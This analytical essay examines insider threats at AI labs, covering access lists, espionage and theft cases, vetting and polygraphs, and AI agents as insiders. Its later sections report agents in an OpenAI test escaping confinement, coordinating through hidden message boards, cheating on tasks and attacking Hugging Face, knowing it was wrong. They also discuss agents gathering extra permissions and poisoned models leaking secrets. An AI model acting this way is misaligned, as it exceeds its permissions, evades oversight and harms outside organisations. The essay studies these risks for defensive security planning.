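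| Source of the information | People | Would a shorter list have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An accomplice with classified access | 21 | Only if it excluded the accomplice |
| Unclassified information | 16 | No |
| Their own memory of classified information | 10 | Only if it had excluded them earlier |
| Theft of classified information | 5 | No, since they had no clearance |
| Restricted but unclassified information | 5 | Not a list of clearances |
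| False claims of access | 2 | No |
| Documents kept after losing access | 2 | Only if it had excluded them earlier |
| An accomplice's memory | 1 | Only if it had excluded the accomplice earlier |

Randy Jeffries, one of the thieves, was a messenger for a company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress. He had lost his clearance with an earlier job, but the company had him tear up classified papers and put them in a dumpster in an alley. Jeffries took a stack home and offered it to the Soviet embassy's military office. A count of clearances would not have included him, and a lab's count of authorised users could similarly leave out the contractor who repairs its servers.

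Two of the cases suggest that a lab should be careful about how it reduces the number of people with access. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the terms of his retirement and took classified documents with him. Brian Orr worked on the computer network that controls US military satellites. When the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011, he retired and took sensitive technical data, which he later sold for $5,000 to an undercover agent he believed to be working for China. A lab that announces a shorter access list a month in advance gives the people about to lose access a reason to resent it and a month to copy files. It would be safer to remove their ability to copy files first and explain the change afterwards.

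### Guards at nuclear sites

Guards, like lab employees, can be a threat as well as a defence against one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American nuclear sites hurried to add guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why this could make a site less secure. A new guard might be an insider who helps attackers. Guards may also leave the work to one another, which Sagan called social shirking. And people who believe they are better protected may take more risks.

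The security argument for short access lists also applies to guards, who have access themselves. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with this argument but doubted that it told sites how many guards to employ. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed only the penalty, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard. The force then became much more effective than it ever did in Sagan's version, and it never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there over the whole range Bunn plotted.

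No public data showed which curve was right, and Bunn thought the answer might differ between sites and countries. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. But a simulation can only show that an effect follows from its assumptions, not how large the effect is at a real site.

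Bunn also pointed out that expanding a guard force quickly can do harm, whatever its final size. Sites that need guards quickly may check them less thoroughly and train them for less time, and existing guards may work such long hours that they become tired and demoralised. Interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American nuclear power plants. The same could apply to AI labs, since Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in 21 months. If rushed hiring raises p, a lab that took ten years to reach 5,000 people could be safer than one that took two.

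Bunn proposed measuring the effect of group size in exercises where mock attackers try to break into a site. Labs could run similar tests on teams of different sizes, with testers posing as recruiters or asking colleagues for files the testers shouldn't have. The results would measure how people respond to a test, and most real recruiters would be harder to study, but the results would still be better than an invented value of p.

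Bunn and Sagan's later *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, collects lessons from actual failures. They consider serious insider cases relatively rare and blame many of them on ordinary organisational habits. Managers put production ahead of security, waived rules, or trusted too much in the group's loyalty. That last mistake may be easier to make in a small team of trusted people who have known one another for years.

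*Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists lessons from a guide to insider threats. Organisations shouldn't assume that background checks will solve the problem, that people will read red flags correctly, or that insiders never conspire. They should also expect insiders to know the security measures and how to get around them. Giving fewer people access doesn't eliminate any of these problems. Another failure described in the guide, not sharing information between units, could get worse if compartments stop one manager from learning what another has noticed about the same employee.

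### Theft cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made graphics chips more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Prosecutors said he stole information about those chips, Google's own AI chips and its networking hardware. The items they listed did not include model weights.

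China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

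A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. Ding's sentence was one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). By October he was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

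For now, the best-known insider theft of AI secrets is a case of someone stealing to start a business. It is weaker evidence that states recruit lab employees than it seemed after the original verdict.

A shorter access list would have prevented only part of Ding's theft. He needed information about graphics chips to do his job, so any reasonable list for that material would have included him. A strict need-to-know rule might have kept him from some of the files on other hardware, depending on how closely his work involved it. Limiting uploads to personal accounts would have addressed the theft more directly. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the copying went on for almost a year.

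The other case is a civil suit that xAI filed in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly copying confidential information about its chatbot Grok to his own devices. The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI* reports that Li was one of xAI's first 20 employees and had broad access to its most sensitive technology. According to the lawsuit, he copied the data on 25 July, days before resigning to join OpenAI.

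In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court or the parties extended it. This emergency measure didn't settle whether Li had stolen anything.

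xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed that suit in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed an amended version and didn't allow xAI to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The claims against Li are in a separate case, which those rulings did not decide.

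If xAI's account is right, a shorter list would almost certainly have failed, because a company that allowed only 20 people to see its most sensitive technology would probably have chosen many of its first 20 employees. That eight people left together also casts doubt on the independence assumption. Leaving for a competitor isn't theft, but it gives people an opportunity and a motive to take files. A lab might face almost no risk for a year and then a great deal in the month when a rival hires half a team.

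Ding and Li are only two cases, and Google and xAI found out about both. An insider whom a state has trained to steal quietly might never appear in a court record. A short access list is more likely to have helped in 2025, when a government staffer accidentally leaked access to 52 xAI models. The staffer probably did not need working access to so many internal models, and xAI would have lost nothing by removing it.

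### Sabotage

For sabotage, the relevant number is how many people can alter the weights, the training data or the code, and these may not be the people who can copy the weights. A contractor who prepares training data could poison it without having access to the model. A lab could cut the number of people with permission to copy the weights from 1,000 to 50 and leave its exposure to sabotage almost unchanged.

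Sabotage has to stay hidden for longer than theft. Discovering a theft doesn't bring back weights that have already left the lab, but the lab loses very little if a colleague finds poisoned data before training starts. The chance of successful sabotage therefore depends both on how many people might try it and on how likely the others are to catch them.

Suppose 1,000 people can alter a training run, each has a 0.1% chance of attempting sabotage in a year, and reviewers catch 95% of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 5%. If the lab cuts the group to 50 people, each still as likely to attempt sabotage, and the remaining reviewers catch only half of the attempts, the chance falls to about 2.5%. In the extreme case where they catch none, the chance is about 5% again, so the cut has not reduced the risk. Automated checks would probably prevent this, but they would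 have to be good enough to replace the people who left.

Bunn's example of guards in a battle shows another way that having more people can help. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the remaining four face four. With 20 guards, the same betrayal leaves 19 against four. A larger team has this advantage against sabotage only where other people can block or undo what the insider does, for example by reviewing code before it runs. It doesn't help in this way against theft, because a thief can copy a file without overcoming anyone.

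The two-person rule works against both theft and sabotage, and in theory it works much better with short access lists. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being willing to act in a given year, there is a 26% chance that a list of 1,000 contains at least two such people, compared with 0.1% for a list of 50. Those two would also have to find each other and arrange to approve the same action. However, 11 of the 27 recent recruits in Herbig's study joined through friends or relatives, so it is too optimistic to assume that conspirators are strangers who meet by chance. Bunn adds that a very small group may not have enough people to apply the rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version, which requires even more people.

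There is less evidence on sabotage than on theft. Herbig studied espionage, and the nuclear cases involve guards and materials rather than software. One AI case supports a shorter access list. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had maliciously interfered with the training of a model. A strict list would stop interns from changing a training run.

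But a lab can stop an intern from making changes to a run without hiding the run from the intern. Except where the code contains secret training methods, the lab can let fewer people alter the code and data while letting many more read them, so it loses fewer of the people who might spot the damage.

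## What vetting and clearances can and cannot do

A lab that shortens its access list wants to keep the safest people on it, and it would need vetting to identify them. The US government has vetted people for secret work since the 1940s, and proposals for labs mostly copy its methods. The government's record is probably the best guide to what a lab could expect.

### What a clearance is supposed to show

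The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5220.6* (1992), a directive on clearances for contractors' staff, defines a clearance decision as a finding on whether giving an applicant access to classified information is "clearly consistent with the national interest". A favourable finding makes someone eligible for access at one of three levels (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and the level must match a documented need. An older Department of Defense regulation forbids giving people classified information solely because of their position or clearance, so they must also need it for their work.

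People often take a clearance as evidence of three different things, and officials can check some of them much better than others.

| What a clearance is taken to show | What officials can look at | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No known foreign or financial pressure | Foreign relatives, business interests, debts, unexplained wealth | Pressure that starts later or leaves no record |
| Reliability at work | Crimes, drug and alcohol problems, past handling of secrets, honesty on the forms | A first offence |
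| Loyalty | Support for acts against the country, or a preference for another one | Loyalties that a person hides |

The evidence is weakest for loyalty. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent, 2017), which officials use to judge applicants, state that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so officials can only look for signs of disloyalty. Henderson (2019), a commentator on clearances, notes that the allegiance guideline concerns unlawful speech or action, and that most of what people would call loyalty problems fall under the guidelines on foreign influence or foreign preference. Contested cases rarely concern allegiance; the ClearanceJobs Blog counted only two in one year at the Defense Department's office for hearings and appeals.

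### How the US process works

An applicant first fills in the SF-86, a long questionnaire on matters such as past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Lying on it is a crime.

Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for 95% of the federal government. At a July 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0* (2026), its director said the agency had carried out 2.7 million investigations and made 668,000 eligibility decisions in the previous year.

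An official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance, using 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and personal conduct. The adjudicator weighs good and bad information about the applicant's whole life. Having a parent in another country could disqualify an applicant if a foreign government might use the parent to pressure them, but strong ties to the United States could outweigh that. Debts from a divorce or a lost job count for less if the applicant dealt with them responsibly. Two careful adjudicators could probably disagree about the same file, but each must refuse the clearance if doubt remains.

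Until recently, the government then waited years before reinvestigating most people. It now relies on continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for new arrests, debts and similar problems. By the time of the hearing it covered 3.8 million people, and a senior defence official testified that it found worrying behaviour significantly sooner than the old reinvestigations. In May 2026, DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractors, who must instead update their questionnaire every five years (DCSA 2026). Its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026) explains that the automated checks work better with current information. The government plans to extend the checks to its low-risk jobs in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a quarterly progress report.

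Continuous vetting helps with the first two rows of the table. It can detect an unpaid debt from the record the debt leaves, but it will usually have no record of a friendly conversation with a foreign recruiter.

### What a private company can copy

A lab can copy the questionnaire, interviews and repeat checks used for government clearances, as the five-tier scheme in the draft SL5 standard does. It can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has already approached an applicant, and an applicant who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting, with extra controls to compensate. A fast-growing lab might have many people with provisional access at once.

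Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a lighter scheme. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities would also answer questions about their contacts with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance. The scheme fits the distinction between visibility and custody fairly well, because the heaviest checks fall on people with custody.

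Financial checks may work less well at a lab than in government. A civil servant who suddenly buys an expensive house attracts attention, but staff at OpenAI's British arm cost the company an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. People paid that much are less likely to sell secrets to cover a debt, but colleagues would also be much less likely to notice if one of them took a foreign service's money.

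### Why most people a screen flags are innocent

Suppose that one in every 1,000 applicants is a spy, and that a lab's screen catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag about eight of the ten spies and about 500 innocent people. A flagged applicant would therefore have less than a 2% chance of being a spy.

The rarity of spies matters more here than the quality of the screen. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the research arm of the US National Academies, counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. The FBI has also caught a few lesser spies in its ranks. At a rate of one spy in 100,000, the same screen would flag about 5,000 innocent people for each spy present.

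Someone who passes the screen has about a one in 4,700 chance of being a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before it. A lab with far more good applicants than jobs could reject everyone the screen flags and lose only 5% of the innocent ones. Treating existing staff this way is much harder. At a company of 5,300 people, about Anthropic's size, the screen would flag roughly 265 innocent employees, and the lab would have to investigate them, move them or keep them in their jobs despite the doubt.

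A second screen helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The table shows how different screens would perform on 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies.

| Screen | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen above | 8 | 500 | 62 |
| Two such screens, flagging only people who fail both | 6.4 | 25 | 4 |
| A polygraph, on generous assumptions | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |

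Different screens would often be wrong about the same people. A trustworthy researcher with parents in Beijing could fail a check on foreign contacts and then fail an interview about the same contacts. The council found no serious research on combining screens in this way.

A screen's flags are also more often correct for common offences than for rare ones. The council thought that disclosing secrets to unauthorised people, including partners at home, was probably far more common than spying. If 5% of a lab's staff had talked to outsiders without permission, nearly half the people the same screen flagged for this would be correctly flagged. A security team would then catch many more leakers than spies, and some of the leakers may have been trying to report a danger.

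### What the National Academies found about polygraphs

The polygraph figures in the table come from an example in the council's review, in which 1,606 people fail the test and eight of them are spies. A polygraph measures bodily responses such as sweating and heart rate while someone answers questions. The council concluded that it could tell lies from truth well above chance, though well below perfection, when examiners asked about a specific incident and the person wasn't trained to beat the test. Accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, where examiners don't know what an employee might be hiding and have to ask general questions. An innocent person may react to those because of a minor lapse.

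A test strict enough to catch most spies would also fail hundreds, perhaps thousands, of innocent people for each spy it caught. If an agency makes the test lenient enough to spare them, it misses most spies. Even in the most lenient of the council's examples, 95% of those who failed were innocent.

Polygraph tests may still be useful because people sometimes confess during them, and the prospect of a test may deter some would-be spies. But the council found no evidence that a working polygraph draws out more confessions than a switched-off one that the person believes is working. It also worried that security officials would trust the results and relax other precautions, and that agencies would lose skilled people whom the tests wrongly flagged or frightened away.

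The National Research Council judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. In 2006 the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using it to screen people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from testing staff this way, so AI labs mostly can't use it. But the council stressed that its calculations applied to any method of similar accuracy. That would include software that flags unusual behaviour, unless a lab could show that its software did much better.

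### Four cleared people who betrayed trust

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with debts and a drinking problem, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house, and in 1989 a colleague reported his new wealth. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He was a devout Catholic and a firm anti-communist, so questions about his opinions would have made him look safer. The FBI never gave him a polygraph. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported that he suspected Hanssen of spying, and the bureau didn't follow it up.

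Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. He had no known debts or foreign handler, so checks on debts and foreign contacts would not have stopped him. He said he wanted the public to know about mass surveillance, and many people consider him a whistleblower. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which he had revealed, was unlawful, and Congress ended it that year. The US government charged him under the Espionage Act, and in 2016 the House intelligence committee said that he was not a whistleblower and that most of what he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. A check that would have stopped him would probably also have turned away people who would only ever have complained internally.

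Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, got a Top Secret clearance although local police had once refused him a gun licence over remarks he made at school. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified documents in an online chat group. His superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. An Air Force inquiry found that some members of his unit held back what they knew because they feared that security officials would overreact.

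These cases are famous because vetting failed, so they don't show how often it fails. Known spying by cleared Americans is rare, at roughly one new case a year per 3 million clearance holders, but nobody knows how much of that is due to vetting and how much to most people being honest. The cases are more useful for showing that colleagues or relatives noticed warning signs in Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira before the authorities acted, and that all three kept their clearances in the meantime. A lab that vets a team and then makes it much smaller will have fewer people who could notice such signs. If its security staff have a reputation for harshness, the people who do notice may keep quiet, as some of Teixeira's colleagues did.

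### What vetting would cost labs that depend on foreign staff

Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. Nationality rules would affect a smaller share, since some of those people are American citizens. Labs don't publish their own figures, but the affected share is probably still large. Just Security also cites a count in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had studied as undergraduates in China.

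On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and Fortune (2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

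Anthropic understood that officials issued the order because they were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It wasn't a response to spying. The order still removed visibility as well as custody, since even employees who could only query the models lost that access. They lost it because of their nationality, whatever their individual vetting might have shown. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

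Even without such an order, a dangerous-capability test might produce information that the law already controls. For some of it, a lab would need a separate licence for each foreign employee and would have to keep that person off the work while waiting. The rules on military technology are stricter and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects labs to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related tests as a result, though not from models in general. Staff would be most likely to learn that a model had become dangerous from those tests, so this restriction would weaken oversight somewhat even if every remaining tester were excellent.

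The government has also offered help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the order to Anthropic, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, which "may include" help with vetting staff. Officials could check names against intelligence files that no company can see. But the government's own new computer system for vetting, due in 2019 for $700 million, was still unfinished in 2024. The committee's chairman that year put spending at about $1.7 billion, including the cost of keeping older systems running.

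California law limits how labs there can vet people on their own. An employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy. A counterintelligence specialist told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate that kind of assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state's rules for a narrow set of jobs.

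Acting on secret recommendations would keep a real spy from learning what investigators know, but it would also prevent an innocent researcher from correcting a mistake. In the example above, about 98% of the people a screen flags are innocent. People who lose a government clearance can ask for a review. A lab that acts on secret recommendations would need a similar process, preferably run by someone other than the manager who wants to remove the employee.

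### Does vetting select people who won't dissent?

Critics worry that vetting favours people who follow rules and avoid conflict, and that such people are less likely to challenge their employer. Some of the criteria support this concern. Under the federal guideline on personal conduct, an adjudicator can treat rule-breaking, disruptive behaviour, releasing an employer's confidential information, or breaking a written promise to an employer as reasons for concern. Someone who broke a confidentiality agreement to expose a danger at one lab could have trouble getting cleared at the next. The SL5 draft also reproduces a government text that lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues as warning signs of insider crime. An engineer who has objected to three releases in a row might look disgruntled to someone who reads only the personnel file.

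Defenders reply that adjudicators judge conduct, not opinions. The Department of Defense's *Appendix D to Part 154* bars security interviewers from asking about non-subversive political beliefs, union membership and views on whether laws are constitutional. In one of the two allegiance cases that the ClearanceJobs Blog counted, a contractor interested in the QAnon conspiracy theory and a militia movement got his clearance. Under these rules, an engineer's opinion that her lab is reckless would not count against her unless she acted on it.

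The reply is right about opinions, but oversight depends on people acting on them. Refusing to sign off on a test result or taking a concern to a regulator is conduct. A fair adjudicator would consider the motive and circumstances, as the federal guidelines require. But those guidelines and the interview rules bind the government, so a lab could copy the questionnaire and leave out the protections.

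There seems to be no study comparing how readily vetted and unvetted people raise concerns, and the best-known cases suggest different answers. Snowden had a clearance and disclosed secrets anyway, so vetting doesn't remove everyone willing to defy an employer. But more than 2,000 government and contractor staff worked on the delayed vetting system, and the committee's chairman asked at the hearing why the project had continued without any of them saying it wouldn't work. Some of them may well have told their managers, and staff also stay quiet about large failing computer projects in organisations that vet nobody.

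Vetting could also discourage dissent even if it did not select for any particular trait. A cleared employee whose next job depends on the clearance has more to lose from a quarrel with management than a colleague who can move to another company. Under continuous vetting, that dependence lasts as long as the person does the work. If a lab's managers control the process, even an employee who passed easily might hesitate to file a complaint about them.

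## AI agents as insiders when they replace staff

AI agents that replace staff still need access to a lab's systems, even though they have no debts or foreign relatives and can't be seduced by an intelligence service. Giving work to agents and hiring fewer people can therefore make a lab's insider risk appear lower without any vetting. Suppose a team shrinks from 40 people to 10 because agents do the rest of the work. Its access list loses 30 names, which looks like what the security proposals recommend, but the agents have to read code, start experiments and change files. If they do this through the accounts of the ten remaining people, the list won't show them.

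The lab does have fewer people whom a spy could bribe or blackmail. Whether it has fewer insiders depends on what counts as one.

### What makes an agent an insider

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways" and argues that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from US government definitions, which require only authorised access and harm, intended or not. The paper focuses on government agencies, but the definitions fit a lab equally well. The paper also points out that most official insider-threat policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", and so may not cover an AI agent.

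AI agents share several features with human insiders. Martin and Mercer expect agents to have access to more information than human insiders do on average, because organisations deploy them to process large amounts of it. Employees tend to collect permissions as they change jobs, and an agent could collect them by telling a manager that it can't finish a task without more access. A model can have a flaw from its training, much as a planted spy has bad intentions from the start, or it can go wrong later because of new data or altered instructions. A foreign intelligence service may be able to manipulate a model through the text it reads, though it can't bribe one.

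The vetting used for staff doesn't work well for AI agents. Martin and Mercer find only loose equivalents for a model, such as its published test results and its training data. The threat of prison won't deter a model, and there is no agreement on who should answer for the harm it does.

It's also unclear whether a model has motives. Martin and Mercer are reluctant to call a model's misleading statements deceit, since the statements may just result from statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions. Pistillo and colleagues list experiments in which models lied, sabotaged work or tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, but caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. Knowing whether an agent has motives would help a lab predict what it will do, but the agent is an insider either way, just as an employee who deletes a training set by accident is still an insider.

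Pistillo and colleagues also count whistleblowing by a model as a possible leak. A lab that agrees will try to stop its agents from reporting anything to outsiders. An agent that replaces an engineer would then have her access but not her freedom to take a concern outside the lab.

### A thousand copies of one model

The formula for the chance of at least one theft assumes that insiders act independently. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they also share any flaw left by training or instruction hidden by a saboteur. The table compares 1,000 independent people with 1,000 copies in the extreme case where either all the copies misbehave or none do. In a given year, each person has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving, and so does the model.

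| Outcome in a year | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that misbehave | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one does | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all of them do | Effectively zero | 0.1% |
| Chance that a given pair both do | One in a million | One in a thousand |

Where a single thief can do the damage, as with stealing model weights, copies of one AI model look much safer than human staff. The copies count as a single insider, so adding another thousand wouldn't raise the risk. But if they do fail, no honest colleagues are left to stop them. A two-person rule is useless if both approvers are copies, because they share the same flaws.

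Copies are also weaker as observers than their number suggests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can't recognise a certain kind of falsified test result. The chance that at least one copy notices it is then at most 80%, however many look. If ten people each had an independent 20% chance of missing it, all ten would miss it about once in ten million times. Real colleagues share habits and training, so they would do worse, but their blind spots would still vary more than those of ten copies.

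When a lab's agents are all copies of one model, that model is an attractive target for sabotage. A spy service has to recruit employees one at a time, whereas a single successful attack on the model's training data could affect every copy. Switching to a new model also replaces all the agents at once, so years of good conduct by the old model may be little evidence of how the new one will behave.

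Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check each other's work, as human colleagues do. That should help, although models trained on similar text by similar methods may share some flaws.

Copies in real use are less alike than those in the table because they have different tasks and read different things. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how similarly they can still behave.

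### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It gave the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, and meant each to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

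These agents were insiders at OpenAI but ordinary outside hackers to Hugging Face. The permissions OpenAI had granted them were a poor guide to what they could reach. OpenAI had allowed them little more than the use of an internal server for installing software packages, but by 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of its research computers. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. One agent also took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company.

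Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, which the company had detected largely with its own AI. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity. But an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The lab didn't act on the warning in time. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal server. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board, and staff erased it as a side effect of rebuilding the server. The agents soon set up another board.

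OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and the third from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined quickly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined to help the group.

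This is strong evidence that copies can fail together, though shared weights are only part of the explanation. Many of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, so they were under similar pressure to cheat. They also influenced one another. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of a model can evidently behave differently, but far too few did so in this case to stop the attack.

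None of the objectors seems to have warned a human. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case, quotes three agents that considered doing so and reports that METR found no evidence that any agent tried. If a thousand employees had watched the same messages for days, at least one would probably have told somebody.

Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. Greenblatt's shorter account (2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Using two models from the same company therefore didn't guarantee that one would resist what the other was doing. Models from different companies might do better, but this case didn't test that.

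All these counts are approximate. The agents produced so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate, which excluded the earlier activity in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

The Hugging Face case was the most serious of several. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activity and notifying other affected organisations. It also reports that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has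 documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Many of these incidents may have been minor, but they make it harder to treat the July incident as a failure specific to one lab.

### How agents can undo compartments

OpenAI had in effect put each of those agents in its own compartment, but 1,200 of them still pooled their information. Agents can also break down the compartments between people during ordinary work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research systems with broad access could show restricted information to people not authorised to see it.

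Dr Chen, the imaginary researcher in the scenario, is allowed only a sanitised summary of another team's training recipe at level 3. Suppose she asks an internal assistant that can search both teams' files why her experiments are running slowly. It might answer with the relevant part of the recipe. Chen wouldn't have broken any rule, and she might not realise that the answer came from a compartment she doesn't belong to. The channel that logs transfers between the teams would have no record of it.

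The lab could limit the assistant to files that the person using it may already see. This wouldn't be enough if the lab had trained the model on its own code and documents, because the model might have learned the recipe. The limit would also make research agents less useful, since they are valuable partly because they combine ideas from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker could poison a model's training data so that it collects or passes on secrets when triggered. Security staff at frontier labs told them that both problems are a growing concern.

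In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of a lab as a "distinct form of insider threat", but include no measures designed specifically for them. They expect defences against states to protect against much of this threat too, and later versions to address it more directly. The five vetting tiers apply to jobs that people hold, so an agent has no tier.

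The SL5 draft limits where agents can work. Models run experiments in confined environments with few privileges, outside the enclaves that hold the weights. Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run inside those enclaves. OpenAI's agents were also in confined environments, and they escaped. The draft's network has no outside connection, which would probably have kept them from reaching Hugging Face, but not necessarily from taking over other research computers inside the lab. The separate protection around the weights would therefore have mattered a great deal.

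### Are agents easier to control than people?

A lab can check an agent far more thoroughly than it can check an employee. It can record every action, read the agent's written reasoning and put the agent through thousands of staged temptations without worrying about privacy or employment law. Models can be tested repeatedly without losing patience, as Martin and Mercer note, and automated tests run very quickly. Because copies of a model are similar, testing one provides information about all of them, whereas even a perfect test of one FBI agent would have revealed nothing about another, such as Robert Hanssen.

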